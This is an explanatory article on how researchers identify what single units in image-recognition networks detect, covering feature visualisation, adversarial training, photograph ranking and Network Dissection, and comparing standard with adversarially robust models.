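# Finding what single neurons in vision networks detect, and comparing standard with adversarially robust models

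## What does it mean for a neuron in a vision network to detect something?

An image-recognition network takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of categories, such as "zebra" or "school bus". It has thousands of small computing elements between input and output, which researchers call neurons or units. For more than fifteen years, researchers have tried to work out what single units respond to, and they have reported units for curves, wheels, dog heads and aeroplanes. They now also use the same methods to compare ordinary networks with robust ones, which are trained on images altered on purpose to cause mistakes. In several of these comparisons, researchers have reported that robust networks have clearer, simpler or more human-like units. How much these findings show depends on what it means for a unit to "detect" something, and the word can mean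 several quite different things.

### From pixels to a unit

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks. The network receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, or small blocks of weights. The layer places a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each number by the matching weight, adds up the products and, in most networks, replaces a negative total with zero. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation with the same weights. A filter with low weights on its left half and high weights on its right gives a large total wherever the picture goes from dark to light. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the first layer of AlexNet, an influential 2012 network, which has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels that move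 four pixels at a time.

The totals from one filter, laid out by position, form an activation map. The filter and its map make up a channel. Each filter in the next layer takes input from all the channels below it, which lets later units respond to more complicated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from InceptionV1, a 2014 network also known as GoogLeNet. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an early channel that responds to short curves to a later one that responds to longer curves, and the large positive weights in the grid lie along a curve.

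Strictly, each position in a channel's activation map is a separate neuron. *Feature Visualization* (2017) distinguishes the neuron at one position from the whole channel, and lets the user study either. Researchers usually treat the channel as a single neuron because all its positions share the same weights and differ only in the part of the image they cover. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that turns an input into one number, with a single channel as the simple case.

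A channel outputs a grid of numbers, so researchers take the grid's average or maximum and call the result the channel's activation. The choice matters because a small bird in the corner of a photograph can produce a high maximum but a very low average.

### Four meanings of "detects"

Take the sentence "this unit detects birds". It could mean any of the following:

1. Of all possible images, images of birds excite the unit most.
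2. The real photographs that excite the unit most strongly show birds.
3. The presence of a bird predicts the unit's activation over the whole range of inputs, including those that excite it weakly or not at all.
4. The network uses the unit to respond to birds, so its handling of birds changes if someone removes the unit.

Feature visualisation shows what maximises a unit's activation by synthesising an image, adjusting its pixels until the unit activates strongly. Its main advantage is that everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, as Olah and colleagues point out, whereas photographs also contain whatever happens to accompany the cause. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studied a unit in InceptionV1 for which many of the most strongly activating photographs show clocks. The synthetic images show curves, and tests with drawn curves also indicate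 that the unit detects curves, though someone going by the photographs alone might call it a clock detector. The drawback of feature visualisation is that it searches over every possible grid of pixels, almost none of which a camera would ever produce.

Editing a photograph is another way to look for what causes a unit to activate. *LINE* (2026) used an image generator to remove one object from a scene and leave the rest alone, then tested units in ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015. Removing the volcano from one picture and the steam train from another reduced the activations of the two units with those labels almost to zero. The edit shows what activates the unit in that picture, but not what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

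The photographs at the top of a unit's ranking can also mislead when nearly all of them show the same thing. Gale and colleagues found a unit in one of AlexNet's late layers for which 59 of the 60 most exciting images showed Monarch butterflies. But their data held 1,241 images of Monarch butterflies, so only about one in twenty excited the unit that strongly, and 72 did not activate it at all. They concluded that none of the units they examined deserved the name "object detector", while granting that how selective a unit must be to qualify is ultimately a matter of terminology.

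In a toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues, six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit activates only for the dogs and the cat. Those three pictures all show pets, but they also all show animals, so the top-ranked pictures alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal". The other three pictures favor "pet", because they show animals that aren't pets and the unit doesn't activate for them. Each concept's score is the number of pictures in which the concept is present and the unit is active, divided by the number in which at least one of these holds. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" two thirds and "animal" one half.

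In a real network, lower activations can account for most of a unit's effect. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the units of ResNet-50 one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On average, the 100 photographs that activated a unit most accounted for about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth accounted for 31%. One unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a description based on its top images would miss the animals.

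The 1.5% needs some care because a hundred photographs are only 0.2% of the set, so each counts for more than seven times as much as the average photograph. The measure also adds up changes in either direction, so many tiny effects can outweigh a few large ones. Cammarata and colleagues instead weighted each level of their curve unit's activation by its contribution to the unit's average output. Strong responses were very rare, but clear and imperfect curves together made up 55% of that average. Neither weighting is obviously right, and how unrepresentative the top images look depends largely on which one is used.

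Whether the network uses a unit is a separate question, which can be tested directly by removing the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced four of the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, to output zero. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the 20 units most important for this task reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene barely changed.

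In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a unit represents a concept only if it activates along with the concept and removing it takes away the concept's role in the prediction. He objects that neither synthetic images nor automatic labels show that role, and he finds earlier removal experiments, with an average loss of around 8% on the affected class, unconvincing. In one network, as many as 37 units were labeled "airplane", and he expects that removing all of them would do little harm. The ski-resort result gives some reason to doubt this, because a small group of units accounted for most of the accuracy on one class. But Bau and colleagues chose that group by its importance, not its labels, so his guess about the 37 remains open. A small loss from removing one unit is also hard to interpret,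 because other units may supply the same information.

A unit can detect very different things depending on which of the four meanings we use. In a hypothetical unit, the activation map is 10 wherever the image contains feathers, 3 wherever it contains blue sky and 0 elsewhere, and the unit's activation is the average of the map. The image that maximises this activation is filled with feathers and contains no bird.

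In an imagined collection of 50,000 photographs, 500 show a bird whose feathers fill 40% of the frame, and 10,000, spread independently of the birds, show blue sky filling half the frame. The unit's activation is at least 4 for every bird photograph and 1.5 for a sky without a bird, so the top images all show birds and most people would label the unit "bird". Over the whole collection, however, about 70% of the variation in its activation comes from the sky, because sky is much more common. If other units already give the network all the evidence of birds it needs, and later layers mainly use this one as evidence for airliners, removing it would leave the recognition of birds intact and harm the recognition of airliners. "Feathers", "birds" and "blue sky" are each a correct answer to one question about this unit, but none of them would lead anyone to expect that removing it harms the recognition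 of airliners.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network misclassify it. To find such a change, one can compute the gradient of the loss (the number that measures the network's error) with respect to the pixels, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the error. Tiny changes to many pixels can together increase the error enough to cause a misclassification.

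Adversarial training builds this attack into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and δ a perturbation from the allowed set S. The inner maximum finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for each image. The outer minimum finds the weights that minimize the average loss under these perturbations. Standard training uses the same formula without the inner maximum.

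No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and take a small step that raises the loss.
3. If the step has left the allowed set, return to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection.
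4. Repeat a fixed number of times, then train the network on the result, with the original label.

An attack stronger than PGD might always exist, but Mądry and colleagues found evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the losses it reached were all similar, with no outliers. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that other attacks that follow gradients wouldn't do much better.

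The allowed set is defined by a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a limit on that size, called the perturbation budget ε. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value. A typical ImageNet budget is 4/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a typical budget is 3 when colour values range from 0 to 1.

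A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an L2 limit of 3 allows every value to change by about two steps out of 255. The same limit also allows three black pixels to turn white, which would exceed the L-infinity limit of 4/255. Changing every value by 4/255 stays within the L-infinity limit but has an L2 size of about 6, twice the L2 limit. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other excludes, and the word "robust" alone doesn't specify which one a network was trained under.

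Robustness usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, often by a lot. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) trained robust versions of three networks, using perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3 and seven PGD steps. Each was 17 to 26 percentage points less accurate than its standard version on unmodified ImageNet photographs. The robust ResNet-50 classified 58% of these photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the standard model, but under attack its accuracy was 36%, compared with less than 1% for the standard model.

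### Why compare the two kinds of network unit by unit?

Adversarial examples suggest that standard networks rely partly on patterns that people do not see. Adversarial training makes many of those patterns useless for lowering the loss, because the attack can alter them within its budget. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) relay the hypothesis that a network forced to ignore changes that people also ignore should end up with internal features closer to human ones. If so, the difference should be visible in single units. Chen and colleagues had a further reason to examine single units. Tests of a whole network can show that robust models classify differently, for instance by relying more on shape than on texture, but not which internal changes are responsible.

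Researchers can't directly observe what a unit detects. They see a display, such as a synthetic image, a row of photographs or a label, and a difference between two displays may come from the networks or from the method that made the displays. The source is especially hard to identify with synthetic images, because feature visualisation and PGD are nearly the same procedure. Both use gradients to change an image's pixels, feature visualisation to raise a unit's activation and PGD to raise the loss. *Feature Visualization* reports that unconstrained optimisation on a standard network produces noisy patterns that seem closely related to adversarial examples, and users add constraints to remove them.

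Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, note that researchers had tuned those constraints mostly on GoogLeNet. To compare models, including a standard and a robust ResNet-50, they reset the most important settings for each one so that the synthetic images excited the units to a comparable degree. They acknowledged that they could not revisit every choice.

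Labels have a similar problem, since a fixed list of concepts may fit one network's units better than another's. Chen and colleagues also warn that a single label does not fully describe what a unit does. A standard unit and a robust unit could respond to exactly the same photographs of dogs, yet visualisations of them could show high-frequency noise for the standard unit and a recognisable muzzle for the robust one.

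## How does feature visualisation build an image that excites a unit?

Feature visualisation keeps a network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels of one picture, whereas training adjusts the weights to suit a large collection of pictures. The basic method is simple, and most later work has focused on the constraints that make the picture readable.

### The basic procedure

The researcher first chooses what to maximise, such as the activation at one position of a channel's activation map, the average over the whole map, or the score for a category like "bell pepper". Maximising the average tends to fill the picture with copies of one pattern, because every position that responds raises the average.

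For a category, researchers usually maximise the raw score rather than the probability that the network computes from it. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, point out that a category's probability can also rise because the scores of other categories fall. However, a picture that maximises the raw score may not show what is particular to that category's unit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that a picture made for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit as well, since the two antelopes look alike.

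The program then does the following:

1. Fill the picture with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat until the activation stops rising, passes a chosen threshold, or the allotted number of steps runs out.

As a formula, each step is

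$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where x_t is the picture after t steps, a(x) the unit's activation and η the step size.

The method goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who named it activation maximisation. They studied two early types of deep network, trained on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 by 12. Larger pixel values can raise an activation without changing the pattern at all, so they fixed the overall size (the norm) of the picture:

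$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x)$$

After each step, the picture was rescaled to norm ρ, the average norm of the pictures in the dataset. The picture that most excites a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's filter. For example, a filter with low weights on the left and high weights on the right gives a picture that is dark on the left and light on the right.

Deeper units have no such simple solution, and gradient ascent could end at many different pictures. Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine random starts and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. When they showed each unit's pattern to the other units, it mostly excited the unit they had made it for. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, however, the ascent no longer led to one pattern, and they suspected that the earlier results had depended on the simplicity of their data. Those patches had 400 values each,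 while a colour picture for an ImageNet network has about 150,000.

The researchers set out to compare networks, and they concluded from the pictures that their two types had learned quite different features.

### Why plain ascent produces noise

On a standard ImageNet network, plain ascent raises the activation but usually produces a picture that means nothing to a person. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives an example from CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The "bell pepper" unit responded strongly to the finished picture, and the network classified the picture as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise, meaning brightness and colour that change abruptly from one pixel to the next.

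Part of the cause is how the layers are built. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide but move four pixels at a time, so along a row some pixels fall under three placements of a filter and others under two. Counting both directions, a pixel away from the border falls under nine, six or four placements. The gradient adds up a contribution from each placement, so it tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a pattern that repeats every four pixels. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, adds to the unevenness because the gradient reaches only the position that held that value. *Feature Visualization* gives these operations as an important part of the explanation, but adds that researchers don't fully understand the patterns.

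The sensitivity of standard networks also contributes to the noise. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, observe that natural images consist mainly of low frequencies, while the gradient often has large high-frequency components. If the ascent runs long enough, some of what the unit detects in photographs tends to appear, but the noise dominates it. The noise is less common in robust models, which matters a great deal when comparing them with standard ones.

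### Penalties, random movements and waves

The most direct remedy is to subtract a penalty:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\,\big[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\big]$$

R(x) is large for pictures that the researcher considers unnatural, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. If R measures the size of the pixel values, each step also shrinks the picture slightly towards a uniform average, which stops a few extreme pixels from dominating.

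Total variation, one choice for R, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 7, while a row of four 0s followed by four 1s has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore removes speckle and leaves broad patches. Blurring the picture slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges and fine textures. A bilateral filter does less damage because it smooths within a region but not across its boundary.

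A second remedy is to move the picture at random before each step. Stripes that alternate at every pixel turn into their negative when the picture shifts by one pixel, so the next step undoes what the last one added. Larger shapes survive the movement. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the picture by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to five degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Even small movements help considerably, especially when combined with a limit on high frequencies.

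In that recipe the limit comes from a Fourier parameterisation. This describes the picture as a sum of waves, from broad shading to the finest stripes, and the program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

Here z holds the numbers that the program adjusts, w scales each wave, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the inverse Fourier transform turns the result into pixels. Natural images have much more energy in coarse waves than in fine ones, so w is larger for coarse waves. Plain gradient ascent applies w twice, once in the gradient with respect to z and again when z is converted to pixels. A wave with ten times the scale factor therefore grows a hundred times as fast for the same gradient with respect to its amplitude. The recipe also changes the colour coordinates, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs.

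The program can still reach every picture in principle. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the change of coordinates only speeds up the ascent or also steers it towards different pictures. The ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it hasn't finished. Yet the change seems to reduce high frequencies even with all other remedies switched off. The distinction may matter little in practice, because the recipe stops after 2,560 steps, and slow-growing waves have less chance to appear by then.

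### Learned image generators

A stronger remedy is to let the program search only among pictures that another network can draw. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator that earlier researchers had trained to reconstruct photographs from the 4,096 activations of a late layer of CaffeNet. Their program adjusts those 4,096 numbers, the code y, and leaves the drawing to the generator G:

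$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\,\big[a(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|\big]$$

The resulting pictures have natural colours and often show one whole object where earlier methods scattered fragments. However, the whole object might come from the generator and reveal little about the unit. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new networks on 2,000 categories each. Half the categories held ordinary photographs, and half held photographs they had altered by shuffling the four quarters, swapping colour channels, or blurring. The generator had been built for normal photographs, but for the altered categories it produced cut-up objects, false colours and washed-out details. Its pictures therefore carry information about the network under study.

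The generator's pictures were best when the network being visualised had the same architecture as CaffeNet. They were worse for GoogLeNet and worse again for ResNet-50. The generator may fit those networks less well, or the gradient may weaken as it passes through more layers. Either way, someone who compared only the pictures could mistake a problem with the method for a difference between the networks. Nguyen and colleagues call it an open challenge to build a generator that works equally well across architectures and so permits comparisons.

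### Several pictures of one unit

A single picture shows at most one thing that excites the unit, and many units respond to several. New random starts rarely help, as the nine starts of Erhan and colleagues already suggested. *Feature Visualization* instead optimises several pictures at once and adds a diversity term that rewards them for differing. For each picture, the program computes a table G with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

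$$G_{ij} = \sum_{u,v} A_i(u,v)\,A_j(u,v)$$

A_i(u,v) is the activation of channel i at position (u,v), so the entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The table describes the textures in the picture without recording where they are. The diversity term is the negative sum of the similarities between the tables of all pairs of pictures a and b, with each table written out as one long list:

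$$C = -\sum_{a}\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{G_a\cdot G_b}{\|G_a\|\,\|G_b\|}$$

The diversity term can change the conclusion about a unit. For one unit in GoogLeNet, the ordinary synthetic image contains eyes and edges that curve downwards, which suggests that the unit detects the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, which suggests that the unit detects fur texture. The photographs that excite the unit broadly support the fur interpretation, and they include a spoon with a surface that resembles dog fur. Another unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars. Units that respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input are called polysemantic.

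The term also creates problems. By pushing the pictures to differ, it can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes. It doesn't separate the facets naturally, so a unit for balls may get pictures that blend several kinds of ball. The researcher must decide how different the pictures should be and how to measure the difference, and the survey by Nguyen and colleagues finds no settled answer. The term would produce varied pictures even for a unit with only one facet.

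Other researchers have looked for facets by starting the ascent from averages of groups of similar photographs. This separates the facets more naturally, but it finds only those that the dataset already contains.

### How much of the picture comes from the researcher?

Each remedy adds an assumption about what pictures should look like, and each can hide something the unit responds to.

| Remedy | Assumption | What it can hide |
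|---|---|---|
| Penalty on pixel size | Pixel values stay near the average | A response to extreme contrast |
| Total variation or blur | Neighbouring pixels are similar | Edges and fine textures |
| Random movements | Small shifts, turns and changes of size are irrelevant | A response to exact alignment or angle |
| Fourier parameterisation | Coarse patterns deserve larger steps | Fine patterns that build up slowly |
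| Learned generator | The picture resembles what the generator can draw | Anything the generator draws badly |
| Diversity term | The unit has several facets | The fact that it has only one |

For the penalties, the mathematics makes the mixture explicit. The picture that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable picture under the distribution

$$p(x) \propto \exp\big(a(x)\big)\cdot\exp\big(-\lambda R(x)\big)$$

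The network determines the first factor, while the researcher chooses the second, a prior that specifies which pictures are likely independently of the network. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the finished picture reflects both what the unit responds to and the preferences built into the penalty.

The value of λ can change which image scores highest for the same unit. Suppose a noise pattern activates a unit at 20 with a penalty of 12, a fur texture activates it at 14 with a penalty of 4, and a smooth brown blob activates it at 9 with a penalty of 1. With λ at 0, the noise scores highest. With λ at 1, the scores are 8, 10 and 8, so the fur scores highest. With λ at 2, the scores are −4, 6 and 7, so the blob scores highest.

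Using the same λ for two networks doesn't make the comparison fair. Multiplying a unit's output by ten and dividing the weights applied to it by ten wouldn't change how the network classifies any picture. But the activation would then count ten times as much relative to the penalty, which would probably make the synthetic image noisier.

An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems takes the objection further, arguing that researchers adjust the procedure as well as the pixels and keep the changes that make the pictures easier to understand. The essay compares this to a scientist who tries one analysis after another until a result becomes significant. Readable pictures produced through such exploration can't test whether a network's units are intelligible. The essay adds that no one has conclusively shown that the high-frequency patterns are absent from real photographs, so a network may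 be using some of what the remedies remove.

The work on generators gives this some support. Nguyen and colleagues tried random settings, chose those that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited a unit and how recognisable it was.

The argument for such assumptions is that without them the image can't be interpreted. Noise that excites a unit demonstrates a weakness of the network, but it reveals little about how the unit responds to photographs. Leaving out the prior is also an assumption, because it treats every possible grid of pixels as equally likely, which is a very poor description of the images a network receives in use. Since some prior is unavoidable, it is more useful to ask whether a given finding survives a change of prior.

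This defence works better for a single network than for a comparison of two. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, comparisons need caution because a prior may favour one of the networks and because different architectures often need different settings to produce their best pictures.

*Feature Visualization* places every version of the method on a spectrum from unconstrained optimisation to searching a dataset. Weak constraints keep the image close to what causes the activation, while strong constraints make it realistic but risk misleading correlations. The paper concludes that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The open problems it lists are how units interact, which units are most worth studying, and how to show all the facets of one unit.

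### Newer methods and vision transformers

By 2023, the 2017 recipe was failing on larger networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the pictures it produced for a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs, however many random movements they added. They had not seen this problem in older networks such as VGG.

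Their method, MACO, separates each wave into a magnitude, which says how strong it is, and a phase, which says where its crests fall. It fixes all magnitudes at their ImageNet average, r, and adjusts only the phases φ:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r\,e^{i\varphi}\big)$$

MACO's justification is that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It needs no penalty and only two random changes to the image, cropping and added noise. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) still describes it as probably the latest method that doesn't use a learned model of images.

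To test MACO, Fel and colleagues made pictures for the output units of a ResNet and showed them to other networks. VGG16 assigned 90% of the MACO pictures to the intended category, compared with 20% of the older recipe's pictures. The researchers also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered copies of a photograph would excite an output unit more. People who had seen MACO pictures did better than people who had seen the older recipe's pictures, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen none.

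Making MACO's pictures look more natural can lower the activation they reach. On one transformer, removing the cropping and the noise more than doubled the activation, from 5.05 to 11.7, but made the pictures less natural. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network uses. The fixed magnitudes also seriously limit comparisons between standard and robust networks. Before any masking, all MACO pictures have the same energy as one another at each frequency, so if one network's units respond to finer detail, their pictures can't show this by having more energy at high frequencies.

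*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximising a unit's activation. For an inner unit, it collects the photograph patches that excite the unit most, then adjusts a synthetic image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as for those patches. To do this, it sorts each channel's values for the synthetic image and for the patches, and pulls each synthetic value towards the real value of the same rank. If a channel has the values 7, 8, 9 and 10 at four positions, and the real patches give 0, 0, 1 and 10, the method keeps the 10 and pulls the other three down towards 0, 0 and 1. This discourages repeated patterns. VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the unit, so that the image for a unit that detects beaks doesn't include the grass behind an animal.

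CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, recognised the category in 67% of VITAL's pictures for ResNet-50, compared with 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also judged VITAL's pictures of inner units closer to the patches that excite those units most. This part of the study favoured VITAL, though, because the method builds its pictures to resemble such patches. VITAL also loses much of the independence from the dataset that made synthetic images attractive, because its pictures are unlikely to show something that excites a unit but appears in no photograph.

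Vision transformers need a different definition of a unit. They cut the picture into square patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and mix information across all the patches in every layer. Zhu and Cangelosi treat one entry of this list as a channel and combine its values over all the patches, much as one averages an activation map. They ran the same Fourier procedure for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's pictures were more diffuse and harder to interpret.

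Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the more global way transformers process a picture. They also report that optimisation becomes harder as networks grow, and ViT-B/16 has about 86 million weights, compared with 4.2 million for the smallest of the other networks. The diffuse pictures could therefore come from the transformer's representation or from less effective optimisation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

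The older remedies remain in use, often for combinations of units. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 random movements to visualise concept vectors, which are directions in a layer that correspond to a concept such as "boat", and reports that plain ascent still often gives high-frequency noise. *SALVE* (2025) combines random movements with penalties on total variation and the size of pixel values to visualise the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

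Zhou and colleagues study similar features in DINOv3, a large vision model, and replace the search for one best picture with sampling. The most extreme picture, they argue, can be very unlike the pictures that typically excite a feature. They draw samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\big(\beta s(x)\big)$$

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, s(x) the feature's activation and β the strength of its influence. A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps, stands in for p(x). At each step the program estimates the finished picture and nudges the current one in the direction that would raise the feature's activation.

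Zhou and colleagues set MACO and their own method to reach similar activations on 100 features. Four people then rated how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92. The diffusion model is also the strongest prior of the methods here. Zhou and colleagues accept that it can favour natural-looking pictures and miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural. If a standard unit responds both to a dog's muzzle and to a pattern that people can't see, this method will tend to show the muzzle.

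## What do real images reveal about a unit, by ranking or by automatic labels?

A researcher can search a large collection of photographs for those that excite the unit, instead of synthesising a picture. This needs no prior, because every picture came from a camera, but the result depends on which photographs are in the collection, how the researcher turns each response into a number, and how many photographs anyone looks at. Automatic labelling replaces the photographs with a word or phrase, and its result depends on the same choices and on the words available.

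### Ranking photographs by activation

A ranking takes four steps:

1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Reduce each map to one number, usually its mean or its maximum.
3. Sort the photographs by that number.
4. Show the first few, either whole or cropped to the region that excited the unit.

Choosing the mean or the maximum in the second step can reverse the order of two photographs. For a standard photograph, each unit in the last convolutional layers of ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 map. Suppose photograph A gives 49 at one position and 0 at the other 48, while photograph B gives 2 everywhere. The mean ranks B first (2 against 1), but the maximum ranks A first (49 against 2).

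Researchers use both the mean and the maximum. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) normally uses the mean but switches to the maximum for one comparison with descriptions written by people. The choice can distort a comparison between networks. If one network's units respond strongly at a few positions and the other's respond weakly over large areas, switching from the mean to the maximum could change one network's top images much more than the other's.

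Labels can also be wrong because features occur together in photographs. Oikarinen and Weng's automatic method labelled one unit in the first layer of ResNet-152 "zebra", though it probably just detects stripes, and another "underwater", though it probably detects blue. People who described the second unit from its top images had made the same mistake. More photographs of the same sort wouldn't help much, because zebras would still account for many of the stripes.

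A unit's top images also depend on the image collection. Oikarinen and Weng ran a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, none of them birds. The top images for the output units of two heron species included dolphins and dinosaurs, so anyone who saw only those images would misidentify what both units detect.

Finally, a ranking shows a tiny share of the inputs, such as nine of the 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set. To look further down, Oikarinen and Weng drew random photographs from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each unit's ranking. Their labels for the units mostly fitted the top 0.1%, but many photographs from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things, only loosely related to the label. Units for simple features such as colours were more consistent.

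This drift doesn't necessarily mean that the units are incoherent. The ImageNet validation set has 50 photographs in each of its 1,000 categories, so even a perfect detector of one category would run out of suitable photographs after the top 0.1% of the set, and the next ones would show something else. Oikarinen and Weng give this shortage as one reason to expect the drift.

The usual remedy is to sample across the whole range of activations. A plain random sample doesn't achieve this, because 20 photographs drawn from 50,000 have only about a 2% chance of including one from the top 0.1%. Dividing the range into bands and taking the same number of photographs from each works better. The display should also show how many of the 50,000 photographs fall in each band, or a viewer may think that strong responses are as common as weak ones.

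### Network Dissection

With a ranking, a person still has to name what the photographs have in common, which is slow for a network with thousands of units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step. They merged five annotated datasets into one, called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For most concepts the annotations mark the exact pixels, while textures and scenes apply to a whole image. The method then treats each unit as if its job were to outline one concept:

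1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all images. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotations, by interpolating between its values, and keep the region above the threshold.
4. For every concept, measure how well the kept regions overlap with the annotated regions.
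5. Label the unit with the concept that overlaps best, provided the score exceeds 0.04.

The score in step 4 is the intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

M_k(x) is the region that unit k selects in image x, L_c(x) is the region annotated with concept c, and the bars count pixels. The score is 1 if the two regions always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts that its units detect, which they call unique detectors, so ten units for "dog" count once.

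A cut-off of 0.04 looks very low, and the threshold in step 2 largely explains it. Each unit selects 0.5% of all positions, however widely it responds. If a concept covers a share p of the image area, and every image has annotations for it, the score can't exceed

$$\frac{\min(0.005,\,p)}{\max(0.005,\,p)}$$

For a concept that covers 10% of the image area, the limit is 0.05, just above the cut-off. For one that covers 20%, it is 0.025, so if sky covered a fifth of the area, a unit that fired only on sky could not get the label "sky". A label becomes unreachable once its concept covers 12.5% of the area. Concepts that cover less than 0.02% can't reach the cut-off either, because the unit's region is too large for them.

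The real limits are more complicated because not every image has every kind of annotation. For each concept, Bau and colleagues add up the areas only over images with at least one annotation from the concept's category, such as texture. Suppose a tenth of the images have texture annotations and a unit fires only in those images. The unit then covers 5% of the positions counted, and the limit for a large texture is ten times higher.

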